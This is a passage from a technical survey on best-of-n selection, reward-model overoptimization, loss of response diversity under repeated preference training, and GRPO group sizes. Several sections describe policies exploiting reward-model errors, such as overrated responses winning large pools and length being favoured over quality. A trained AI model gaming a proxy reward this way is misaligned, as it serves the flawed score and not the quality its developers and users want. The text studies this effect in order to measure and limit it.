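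Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that true reward under best-of-n has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, but this is too general. Suppose that responses are bad if the proxy ranks them in the bottom half, good from there to the 99th percentile, bad up to the 99.99th, and good above that. Best-of-n then picks a good response 49% of the time with a pool of one, 90% with ten, 10% with 1,000, and over 99.9% with 100,000. A single peak is guaranteed if true reward rises with the proxy's ranking and then falls, which is probably the usual case. But a developer who finds one peak can't be certain that it is the only one.

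### Coverage and the best pool size

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how close best-of-n can get to a better policy $\pi^*$ when the reward model is imperfect. They measure the reward model's error by $\varepsilon$, the square root of its average squared error on the policy's ordinary responses. They also need the policy to produce good responses often enough for a pool to contain them, which they measure with a coverage coefficient:

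$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

If $\pi^*$ picks at random from the best tenth of the reference model's responses, every ratio is 10, so $C = 10$. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of $\pi^*$ by at most

$$\frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

The first term is the risk that the pool contains nothing good enough, and it shrinks as the pool grows. The second is the risk of picking a mistake, and it grows because best-of-n can make any response up to $n$ times as likely, which can multiply the average squared error by up to $n$. With $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the sum is 0.67 at $n = 16$, 0.19 at $n = 160$, 0.33 at $n = 1{,}000$ and 1.0 at $n = 10{,}000$. Constants would change these numbers, but the sum would still fall and then rise. Huang and colleagues also construct cases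 where the loss does grow like $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, so the rise isn't just the result of a loose bound.

How well best-of-n does with a well-chosen $n$ depends on the largest ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for any response. If that maximum is modest, best-of-n with a pool slightly larger than the maximum does about as well as any algorithm could, with a loss proportional to $\varepsilon$. If $\pi^*$ makes a few responses far more likely than $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does, the maximum can be huge while the average $C$ stays small. In the worst such cases, the loss shrinks only like $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, even with the ideal pool size. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ is about 0.046, or 4.6 times $\varepsilon$.

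Their alternative is a pessimistic algorithm, meaning one that distrusts high scores on responses the policy rarely gives. It multiplies each response's probability by

$$\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score, $\beta$ sets the caution, and $\lambda$ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm estimates $\lambda$ from the pool, then goes through the responses and accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.02$, the cutoff is 0.8, and even a perfect score makes a response only ten times as likely. That cap stays the same however many responses the developer samples. A larger pool makes the algorithm more accurate without adding selection pressure, as in soft best-of-n with a fixed temperature.

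Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K, using Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini as the policy. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with taking a single response:

| Reward model | Best of 8,192 | Pessimistic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

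Pessimism gave a clear benefit only with the weakest reward model. The comparison also favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues tuned $\beta$ but fixed the best-of-n pool at a very large size. They suspect that best-of-n did well because each answer was either right or wrong. The ideal policy then picks at random among correct answers, so the average and maximum ratios are equal, and their theory predicts best-of-n will be close to optimal.

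### The answer for win rate

Sriraman and Block argue that average reward is the wrong target when the only evidence of quality is which of two responses someone prefers. They measure the reward model's error by $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, the share of random pairs that it orders wrongly, and ask how far best-of-n falls short in win rate. Apart from constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

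$$n\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + \mathcal{E}_n(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term is the share of $\pi^*$'s probability that selection cannot reproduce if it can multiply each response's original probability by at most $n$. With the best $n$, no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a logarithmic factor. This conclusion differs from Huang and colleagues' because the win rate counts a terrible response and one slightly worse than its competitor each as a single loss, so the rare terrible responses that make best-of-n suboptimal for average reward hardly affect it.

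The choice between the two measures depends on whether the size of a win or loss matters. In medical advice, where one dangerous answer may outweigh many small improvements, average reward is the safer target, provided the rewards penalize dangerous answers heavily enough.

The first term still grows with $n$, so a large enough pool fails here too. But the bound doesn't help in choosing a pool size. If a reward model gets 25% of pairs wrong, the first term is already 1 at $n = 4$, and a win rate can't fall short by more than 1. Best-of-4 often works well with reward models of about this accuracy, so the bound must be very pessimistic for typical errors.

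Sriraman and Block's remedy is simpler than the pessimistic algorithm. The developer samples $n$ responses and picks one at random from the top $n/M$. With $n = 160$ and $M = 16$, the choice is among the top ten. However large the pool, no response becomes more than about $M$ times as likely as it would be in a single sample. In the earlier example with rare huge errors, using $M = 16$ with a very large pool would pick an overrated response only 1.6% of the time, and the quality gain would level off at about 1.94 standard deviations. Best-of-n gains slightly more at its peak, but loses all of that gain as the pool grows further. The developer still has to choose $M$, but can then sample more responses without making the result worse.

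### Penalising unfamiliar responses

The two capped methods treat all high-scoring responses alike. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) instead tries to detect unreliable scores. Its method, called caution, trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical responses from the policy. The network's predictions should be worse for unusual responses, so caution lowers each response's score in proportion to the prediction error, then selects the response with the highest adjusted score.

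They sampled up to 512 responses per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and scored them with OASST, the weakest reward model in Huang and colleagues' comparison. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K questions. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any pool size, then the accuracy at 512:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
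| Reward model with caution | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Caution removed most of the decline on GSM8K and also raised the peak. Two newer small reward models showed the same rise and fall on these questions, so the problem isn't specific to OASST.

On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response worked best. Using the reward model there made selection worse, and caution only partly corrected this. Some of caution's benefit may also come from detecting formatting errors. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a long wrong answer first out of 1,000 responses, while adding caution moved it to 996th. They suggest that the answer was unfamiliar to the predictor because it didn't follow the required format. A simple format check might also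 have caught it.

The predictor had to match the reward model's representations well, but not too well. Larger predictors matched them more closely but gave lower accuracy, probably because they also predicted unusual responses well. Using a random network's representations instead, a common method in reinforcement learning, helped much less.

### When the winners become training data

Nearly all of these experiments select a response when someone uses the model, and leave the policy itself unchanged. Direct evidence from training is thinner. Gao and colleagues also trained policies with reinforcement learning and again saw the gold score rise and then fall, following

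$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

with different constants. Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so a safe KL limit for one method doesn't transfer to the other. The two looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits DPO and related methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores. A quadratic in $d$, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fits about equally well. Overoptimization therefore doesn't require a separate reward model, though it probably isn't why DPO did worse when Xiao and colleagues paired the best and worst responses from very large pools.

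Fine-tuning on best-of-n winners involves the same selection mistakes as using best-of-n to choose answers for users. In the example with rare huge errors, 6% of the winners from pools of 64 are overrated responses, compared with 0.1% of the policy's ordinary output. Training on these winners teaches the policy to repeat the mistake on new prompts, whereas a mistake in choosing an answer for a user affects only that answer. A pool size that is safe for one round of fine-tuning can therefore be far too large for two. If the policy absorbed the first round perfectly and the developer repeated it with the same reward model, 98% of the second round's winners would be overrated, as if they came from pools of 4,096.

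In practice, fine-tuning transfers only part of the selection to the policy, which slows both the improvement and the damage. The two may not slow equally, since a policy can probably learn to write longer answers more easily than better ones. The DPO study found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and that correcting for length in training didn't prevent overoptimization.

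Training can also amplify the reward model's mistakes more than selection from a pool can. Best-of-n needs a pool of about 1,000 to raise a mistake's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand. A trained policy could make only this change, with a KL divergence of just 0.006 nats from the original policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that, when errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence while being no better than the original. A KL penalty wouldn't rule these policies out, although training might never find them.

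One protection during training is to collect fresh comparisons and retrain the reward model between rounds. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ such rounds would raise the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$, where $\beta$ is the constant from the reinforcement learning curve. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last and that distances add up across rounds. Aouad and colleagues also leave to future work testing their rule for matching selection to the amount of data on policies trained on the winners.

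## How quickly does repeated selection reduce the variety of responses?

A policy's responses can become less varied even if the reward model makes no mistakes. Best-of-n moves probability towards high-scoring responses, so the winners' scores are more alike than the scores of ordinary samples. With normally distributed rewards, the standard deviation of the winners' scores is 83% of the original with pools of two, 70% with pools of four and 43% with pools of a hundred.

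Developers usually want this narrower spread of reward, and selection can produce it without removing distinct answers or whole styles. For example, a request for a poem about autumn has thousands of good answers. The best-of-n multiplier, $nF^{n-1}$, depends only on how a response's score ranks, so two poems with equal scores keep the same relative probability. If sad and cheerful poems have the same distribution of scores, selection on average doesn't change their proportions at any pool size.

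Small differences in score accumulate, though, so repeated selection can nearly eliminate a kind of response that readers only slightly disfavor. Suppose that half of the policy's poems rhyme and that rhyming adds 0.2 Bradley–Terry points, so a reader prefers the rhyming version of an otherwise equal poem 55% of the time. One round of such choices from very large pools raises the share of rhyming poems from 50% to 55%. If the policy learns to match the distribution of chosen poems after each round, the share reaches 88% after ten rounds and 98% after twenty.

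A single measure of variety can mislead. Researchers often use entropy, the average of $-\log p$ over responses, where $p$ is the probability the policy gives each response. Entropy is zero if the policy always gives the same answer and 1.39 nats if it has four equally likely answers. But it can stay high while every answer expresses the same opinion in different words.

### Tournament size in genetic algorithms

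Researchers studied this loss in genetic algorithms long before language models. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, such as delivery routes, and scores the fitness of each. In tournament selection, it draws $t$ candidates at random and keeps the fittest as a parent, which is best-of-n selection with $n = t$. It repeats this until it has as many parents as the population has members, then recombines and mutates the parents to make the next generation.

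Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, compared selection methods by how fast a population converges. One measure is takeover time, the number of generations the single best candidate needs to fill the population when nothing mutates. If the best candidate starts as one in 1,000, its expected share passes 99.9% after 13 generations with tournaments of two, 7 with tournaments of four, and 4 with tournaments of sixteen.

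In 1995, Miller and Goldberg, in *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*, modelled tournament size as the control on selection pressure and extended the model to noisy fitness scores. If fitness and noise are normally distributed with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$, one generation raises average fitness by

$$c_t\,\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

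where $c_t$ is the average of the largest of $t$ standard normal values (0.56 for two, 1.03 for four). The model accurately predicted convergence on a simple test problem, where fitness is the number of ones in a string of bits.

The formula also shows that progress slows as the population converges, because $\sigma_q$ shrinks while the noise stays constant. If both start at 1 and $\sigma_q$ falls to 0.5, the gain per generation falls by about two thirds. The same should happen in preference training when a policy's responses become so similar in quality that the judge's errors decide most comparisons.

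Blickle and Thiele (1996) measured the cost in variety. They defined loss of diversity as the share of the population that selection never picks, and estimated it for tournaments of size $t$ as

$$t^{-1/(t-1)} - t^{-t/(t-1)}$$

This equals the share of probability that best-of-n moves, which is 25% for tournaments of two. The estimate therefore counts only the expected shortfall among the weaker candidates and leaves out candidates that miss selection by chance.

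In 2002, Motoki, in *Calculating the Expected Loss of Diversity of Selection Schemes*, included luck and found larger losses. In a large population, tournaments pick a candidate at fitness quantile $F$ an average of $tF^{t-1}$ times, and miss it completely with probability $e^{-tF^{t-1}}$. Averaging over all candidates gives the expected loss:

| Tournament size | Blickle and Thiele's estimate | Motoki's value, large population |
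|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 37% |
| 2 | 25% | 43% |
| 4 | 47% | 56% |
| 10 | 70% | 73% |
| 20 | 81% | 83% |

A tournament of one copies candidates at random, which still leaves 37% of the population without a copy. Biologists call such chance losses genetic drift. With tournaments of two, even the fittest candidate has a 14% chance of leaving no copy. The two columns converge because chance has less effect in larger tournaments.

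### How a policy differs from a population

Chance losses of this kind also occur in a language model's training data. If one response in 1,000 uses a particular style, a random set of 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. But the policy could already write in that style before training, and the style's absence from one dataset doesn't by itself remove that ability. A genetic algorithm keeps no record of an unselected candidate and can recover it only through mutation or recombination.

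Competition is also more local in preference training than in a genetic algorithm, where all the candidates in the population usually compete for the same places. In preference training, responses compete only with others for the same prompt, so a good recipe can't displace a good condolence letter.

A policy can lose variety faster than a population because training on some responses changes the probabilities of similar responses that nobody sampled, including responses to other prompts. If the winning recipes and work emails all use bullet points, the policy may start using them in condolence letters too. Tournament formulas leave out this effect, so they give a poor estimate of how fast a real policy will lose variety.

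### Retraining on chosen samples

Ferbach and colleagues replace the population with a probability distribution. In each round, people choose one of $K$ samples by Luce's rule, and the next model copies the distribution of chosen samples exactly. If $r_*$ is the highest reward that the first model can reach, then each round satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^r] \ge \mathbb{E}_t[e^r] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t(e^r)}{e^{r_*}}$$

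The average of $e^r$ cannot exceed $e^{r_*}$, so its total gain over all rounds is finite. The variance must therefore shrink to zero, and the average must rise to its maximum. If the first model gives the highest-reward responses some probability, the process ends with only those responses, in their original proportions. Yang and colleagues found the same limit for a perfect selector.

As in a single round, a larger pool can at most double the guaranteed gain from two responses. Pool size therefore affects how fast the model narrows and has no effect on where it ends up. The earlier example, in which half of the responses are good and the chooser prefers a good one to a bad one 75% of the time, shows the difference in speed:

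| Responses compared | Rounds until under 1% are bad, noisy chooser | Same, perfect selector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 |
| No limit | 5 | 1 |

The factor of two applies only to the guaranteed minimum speed, and the actual speed can depend much more on pool size. If one response in 1,000 is far better than the rest and the chooser almost always picks it when it appears, pools of two at most double its probability each round, while pools of sixteen can multiply it by almost sixteen.

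More rounds also make selection stronger. Ferbach and colleagues show that $t$ rounds with very large pools give the same policy as standard training with a KL coefficient of $1/t$. One round therefore corresponds to a coefficient of 1, and ten rounds correspond to 0.1.

Their image experiments show that selection can narrow a model's output in ways the reward does not specify. They repeatedly retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes such as aeroplanes and cats. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the generator eventually produced almost only aeroplanes. They then changed the reward to the classifier's probability for its most likely class, whichever class that was. This reward does not target a particular class, but the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became increasingly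 uneven. These experiments did not vary $K$.

### Mixing in the original data

A developer can limit the narrowing by adding real data, or samples from the first model, to each round's training set. If a share $s$ of the training set is chosen samples and the rest comes from the original distribution, every response keeps at least a fraction $1-s$ of its original probability, regardless of the pool size or number of rounds. For example, if half of the data comes from the original distribution, no response can become less than half as likely as it was at the start.

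Pool size matters more for the responses that gain probability. One round of choices multiplies a response's probability by less than $K$. If $M$ is the largest total increase over all rounds, it can be no greater than the solution of

$$M = (1-s) + sKM$$

which is $M = (1-s)/(1-sK)$, provided that $s < 1/K$. The KL divergence from the original distribution is at most the logarithm of this number, and Ferbach and colleagues' theorem gives the same bound in different notation. With 10% chosen samples, the limit is 0.12 nats for $K = 2$, 0.41 for $K = 4$ and 1.50 for $K = 8$. From $K = 10$ the theorem gives no limit, though the floor of 90% of each response's original probability still applies.

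In the experiment with classifier confidence, adding real images kept the class proportions roughly equal. Selection still raised the average reward, which then levelled off.

### Repeated preference optimization

Developers who repeat DPO or a similar method often use the latest policy both to generate new responses and as the new reference model. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse these choices mainly for Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO. IPO rewards a response for its probability $w(y)$ of beating a randomly sampled comparison response, so its optimal policy is

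$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{w(y)/\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the KL coefficient.

The comparison responses affect how sharply the policy separates good answers. Suppose that answers A and B beat poor answers equally often, so comparisons with poor answers can't separate them. Suppose also that A beats B 75% of the time and that the reference model gives both the same probability. With $\lambda = 0.1$, training makes A 1.3 times as likely as B if 10% of the comparison responses are A or B, and 9.5 times as likely if 90% are.

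Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this for preferences with a sufficiently consistent order. As the policy improves, it samples more good answers, which sharpens it further in the next round. Choosing comparison responses from the top of a larger pool would probably sharpen the policy in the same way, but Chen and colleagues always compare two independent samples and do not vary pool size.

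Replacing the reference model has a stronger effect. In their model, each new reference is a weighted geometric average of the current policy, with weight $\alpha$, and the original reference, with weight $1-\alpha$. If the process settles, the final policy is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{w(y)/(\lambda(1-\alpha))}$$

with the original reference in this formula. Setting $\alpha = 0.9$ is therefore like dividing the KL coefficient by ten. For two equally likely answers, one of which wins 75% of the time, and $\lambda = 1$, the better answer ends with a probability of 56% if the reference never changes and 92% if $\alpha = 0.9$. If the current policy fully replaces the reference every round, its probability approaches 100%.

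Chen and colleagues conclude that mixing in a diverse baseline cannot fundamentally prevent concentration. That conclusion is too strong when $\alpha$ is below 1, because the original reference still limits how far the policy can move, though the limit may be very loose. Ferbach and colleagues train the model to imitate the original data directly. Chen and colleagues' baseline has a weaker role, because it supplies comparison responses or part of the penalty.

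If preferences are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, the policy may never settle. It shifts towards rock, then towards paper because paper beats rock, and so on. In the three-way example that Chen and colleagues analyse, the policy never settles if it fully replaces the reference and supplies some of the comparison responses. A fixed reference or a stronger KL penalty can prevent this.

A simulation without a language model also applied the update formula to preferences derived from human ratings of four responses per prompt. In 4,924 cases where the preferences had a consistent order, weaker penalties and more replacement of the reference drove entropy towards zero. In 118 cases where the preferences were circular, the same changes produced larger swings. Some of the cycles probably arose because the setup compared each pair of responses on a randomly chosen quality.

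### When people want different things

Collapse onto one kind of response depends partly on the assumption that every choice follows the same reward. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026) instead use two conflicting rewards, with each selection following the first with probability $q$ and the second otherwise. They prove that the model keeps both kinds of response, in proportions close to $q$ and $1-q$, when pools are very large and the rewards favour clearly different responses.

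The proportions become less certain if the rewards overlap. If each reward gives the other side's favourite a tenth of the weight it gives its own, an even split stays between 44% and 56%. With the same overlap and a 10% minority, the theorem no longer guarantees that the minority's favourite survives.

Small pools are a more serious problem for minorities. Suppose that there are two kinds of response and that each person always picks their favourite kind if the pool contains it. If a share $q$ of people prefer the first kind, and it currently makes up a share $a$ of responses, its share in the next round is

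$$q\left[1-(1-a)^K\right] + (1-q)\,a^K$$

When $a$ is small, this is about $qKa$. The minority's favourite therefore recovers only if $K$ is larger than $1/q$. Otherwise it dies out, because too few pools contain it for the minority to choose. The final shares are:

| Responses compared | Favourite of a 30% minority | Favourite of a 10% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 12% | 0% |
| 8 | 28% | 0% |
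| 16 | 30% | 7% |
| 64 | 30% | 10% |

Here, pool size does change where the process ends. Larger pools reduce variety faster when everyone agrees, but they can preserve minority tastes when people disagree.

Falahati and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 are less encouraging than their theorem. With two equally frequent preferences for different classes, the entropy of the image classes was 1.10 nats, compared with 0.03 for a single preference. But when one preference applied 30% of the time and the other 70%, the entropy was 0.04. A 30/70 mixture of two classes would have an entropy of 0.61, so the less often preferred class must have almost vanished. The theorem assumes very large pools and perfect retraining, and the experiment doesn't show which assumption failed.

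The effect also appeared in a language model. Falahati and colleagues retrained Qwen-2.5-1.5B for 30 rounds on its own chosen responses, using one reward for helpfulness and another for safety. They measured variety by Distinct-2, the share of two-word sequences that are distinct. Distinct-2 was about 0.60 when the rewards alternated and 0.47 to 0.49 with either reward alone. Alternating also kept both helpfulness and safety competitive, while training on one reduced the other. Distinct-2 measures wording, so these figures don't show that the model kept a wider range of opinions. The comparison varied the rewards, not the pool size.

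A separate toy simulation did isolate pool size, by using a single selection rule with pools of 16, 32, 256, 512 and 1,024. Over 20 rounds, reward rose and variety fell more slowly with the smaller pools. The curves for pools of 256 or more were almost the same, with variety falling quickly and then levelling off. This supports the prediction that, when choice is noisy, enlarging an already large pool has little further effect. However, the smallest pool was as large as the biggest in most published recipes, and a toy distribution can't show how quickly a language model's responses would lose variety at $n = 2$ or $n = 5$.

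### Offering users several responses

Losing variety also makes later sampling less useful. Suppose 51% of users prefer answer A and 49% prefer answer B. A policy that always gives A satisfies 51% of users, however many responses they see. If the policy instead gives each answer half the time, a user who sees two responses has a 75% chance of seeing the one they prefer, and a user who sees five has a 97% chance.

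Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, generalise this example. They measure how often users prefer at least one of $k$ responses to a single response from any competing model, counting identical responses in favour of the $k$. They prove that a suitable policy can guarantee a rate of

$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

and that no method can guarantee more in general. Best-of-n has the same win rate against its own starting policy, but this guarantee covers every possible competitor. Here $k$ is the number of responses a user sees when using the finished model, which can differ from the number compared in training.

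To find such a policy, Cai and Zheng define a game with $k+1$ players, each of whom submits one response and wins if the user likes it best. If all players use the same policy and none can gain by switching to another, that policy achieves the guarantee. Offering the majority's favourite is a poor strategy when everyone else already offers it.

Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. When a majority prefers one answer, the policy gives that answer every time, so its guaranteed win rate can stay close to 50% however many samples the user sees.

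The more varied policy has a drawback for users who see only one response. A policy designed for four responses guarantees 80% when users see four or more, but the general guarantee falls to 20% when they see one. A developer therefore has to know how people will use the model before deciding how much variety to keep.

### Selecting for variety within the pool

Genetic algorithms offer a way to keep variety without changing the reward. *Runtime Analysis of Probabilistic Crowding and Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation* (2018) examines probabilistic crowding, in which each new candidate competes only with its most similar parent. One of the two survives, chosen at random with probability proportional to fitness. This weak selection is meant to stop groups of less fit candidates from disappearing.

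A developer could apply the same idea to a pool of responses by grouping similar ones and keeping the best of each group. Yuan and colleagues did something similar when they removed duplicate solutions to mathematics problems, but they counted distinct solutions only in the training set, not in the trained model's answers.

Choosing a winner from each group instead of from the whole pool weakens selection. If a pool of 16 responses contains four equal groups whose scores have the same normal distribution, each winner is only the best of four. The average reward gain is 1.03 standard deviations, compared with 1.77 for the best of all 16. Getting the larger gain in every group would take a pool of 64, with 16 responses per group.

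The result depends on what counts as similar. Grouping by wording could keep four paraphrases of the same opinion, while grouping by opinion could keep four different views written in the same style.

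## Does group size play the same role in reinforcement learning?

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, learns from every response in a group, whereas best-of-$n$ training learns only from the best one. Increasing the group size $G$ mainly makes each update less noisy, while a larger pool in best-of-$n$ training makes selection stronger. $G$ also affects which prompts the policy learns from most, and possibly which correct answers it keeps.

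Nearly all the evidence comes from tasks with right-or-wrong rewards, such as mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

### One update, step by step

For each prompt, the developer samples $G$ responses, scores them, and gives response $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the rewards in that group. Training then pushes up the probability of responses with positive advantages and pushes down the rest, in proportion to the advantage. An older method, PPO, trains a second neural network to predict the average reward. GRPO uses the group's mean instead, which saves memory and computation.

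Suppose one of four responses is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct response gets an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If two of the four are correct, the advantages are 1 and −1. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal.

Best-of-4 would also pick the one correct response, but the target of best-of-n rises with the pool size. GRPO has no such target, and how far it moves the policy depends on the learning rate, the number of updates and any KL penalty.

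The reason is easiest to see without the division by the standard deviation. Write $s_i$ for the change in the model's parameters that most directly makes response $i$ more likely. If the developer compares each reward with the average of the other $G-1$, the update is the average over all pairs in the group of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(r_i - r_j)(s_i - s_j)$$

A group of two has one such pair and a group of 16 has 120. The expected value of every pair is the gradient of the policy's average reward, so averaging more pairs reduces the noise without changing the expected direction. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* that subtracting the full group mean, as GRPO does, only multiplies this expected value by $(G-1)/G$. A slightly higher learning rate makes up for that.

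Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *It Takes Two* that GRPO works mainly by contrasting good responses with bad ones, as DPO does, and that a larger group only improves the estimate of this contrast. In a group of two with one right answer, the advantages are 1 and −1, so the update resembles DPO on a freshly sampled pair. Their argument holds if the developer leaves out the division by the standard deviation, but with the division, the group size $G$ also changes the expected update.

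### Groups without a signal

If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, a group is all right or all wrong with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

At $p = 0.1$, this is 82% for groups of two and about 19% for groups of 16. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call these silent groups. They estimated how common such groups would be on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each:

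| Group size | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent groups | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

They add that 11% of the problems would give no training signal at any group size, because Llama solved them either every time or never. This is too pessimistic, because a large enough group would sometimes contain a correct answer to a problem that the model rarely solves. A problem that it solves 1% of the time has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts.

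The share of silent groups also overstates how much small groups lose. At $p = 0.1$, most silent pairs consist of two wrong answers, which are plentiful. A correct answer is wasted only if its partner is also correct, which happens 10% of the time. Eight pairs therefore use 1.44 correct answers on average, while one group of 16 uses 1.6. The larger group still compares each correct answer with many more wrong ones, which makes the contrast less noisy.

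A variant called DAPO discards groups whose responses all receive the same reward and samples replacements. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) tested this step on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learning an arithmetic game. It made each update take over 25% longer and did not improve accuracy.

For groups that do give a signal, Bay and Yearick prove an exact formula. If $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct, the GRPO update is

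$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\left(\bar{s}_{\text{right}} - \bar{s}_{\text{wrong}}\right)$$

where $\bar{s}_{\text{right}}$ and $\bar{s}_{\text{wrong}}$ are the averages of $s_i$ over the right and wrong responses. The first factor is the standard deviation of the group's rewards: 0.43 for one correct answer in four, 0.5 for an even split, and zero for a silent group. Bay and Yearick describe it as the size of the update, but the difference in brackets also varies in length.

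They use the first factor to work out how large a group should be. Its average approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ as the group grows, and it reaches a share $1-\varepsilon$ of that limit once

$$G \ge \frac{1}{8\,\varepsilon\,p(1-p)}$$

approximately. For 95% of the limit, this gives 10 responses at $p = 0.5$, 28 at $p = 0.1$ and 53 at $p = 0.05$. The exact numbers are 11, 36 and 69. The rule falls short for hard prompts because it doesn't fully account for silent groups.

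The rule shows when a group behaves like a very large one, but a group of that size may not be the best use of computation. At $p = 0.05$, a group of eight reaches only 54% of the limit, but the developer could use the 61 responses saved on other prompts.

### Which prompts count most

In a group of two, a correct response gets an advantage of 1 if its partner is wrong, which has probability $1-p$, and zero otherwise. A wrong response gets −1 with probability $p$. Writing $x = 1$ for a correct response and $x = 0$ for a wrong one, the expected advantage is

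$$x - p$$

For very large groups, Wu and colleagues show that it becomes

$$\frac{x - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

The divisor is smallest for very hard and very easy prompts, so large groups give those prompts extra weight. Bay and Yearick's formula also covers the sizes in between. The table shows the weight that the average update puts on raising a hard prompt's success rate, relative to a prompt that the policy solves half the time:

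| Group size | Prompt solved 10% of the time | Prompt solved 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 64 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| No limit | 1.7 | 5.0 |

With groups of two, GRPO raises the average success rate $p$. With very large groups, it raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which rises more steeply when $p$ is near 0 or 1. Both averages are highest when the model solves every prompt, but they give priority to different prompts. This difference would remain even with unlimited data, so a larger group does more than reduce noise. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the extra weighting and treat it as a design choice whose value is still unclear.

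At common group sizes, dividing by the standard deviation modestly increases the share of the update that goes to very easy and very hard prompts. In a simulation with success rates from Big-Math and groups of eight, prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% received 17.0% of the total update with the division and 14.3% without it. In the large-group limit, the share with the division would be 24.7%. The hardest quarter of prompts reached a 99% success rate with the division and 88% without it.

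Each simulated prompt had its own single parameter, so learning on one prompt could not affect another. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is at most 0.5, makes every update at least twice as large, so some of the advantage on hard prompts may reflect faster learning overall.

### More prompts or more responses per prompt?

If the number of responses per update is fixed, larger groups leave room for fewer prompts. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) analysed this trade-off and derived an optimal group size. Gong and colleagues refined the result for the version without division by the standard deviation. With $N$ responses in total, the average squared error of the update is

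$$\frac{1}{N}\left(c_1 G + c_2 + \frac{c_3}{G-1}\right)$$

The constant $c_1$ measures how much the ideal update differs between prompts, and its term grows because fewer prompts represent the dataset less well. The constant $c_3$ measures the noise from comparing a response with only a few others. The best group size is

$$G^* = 1 + \sqrt{c_3/c_1}$$

If $c_3$ is 49 times $c_1$, the best group size is 8. The part of the error that depends on $G$ would then be the same for groups of 2 and groups of 50, and more than three times as large as for groups of 8.

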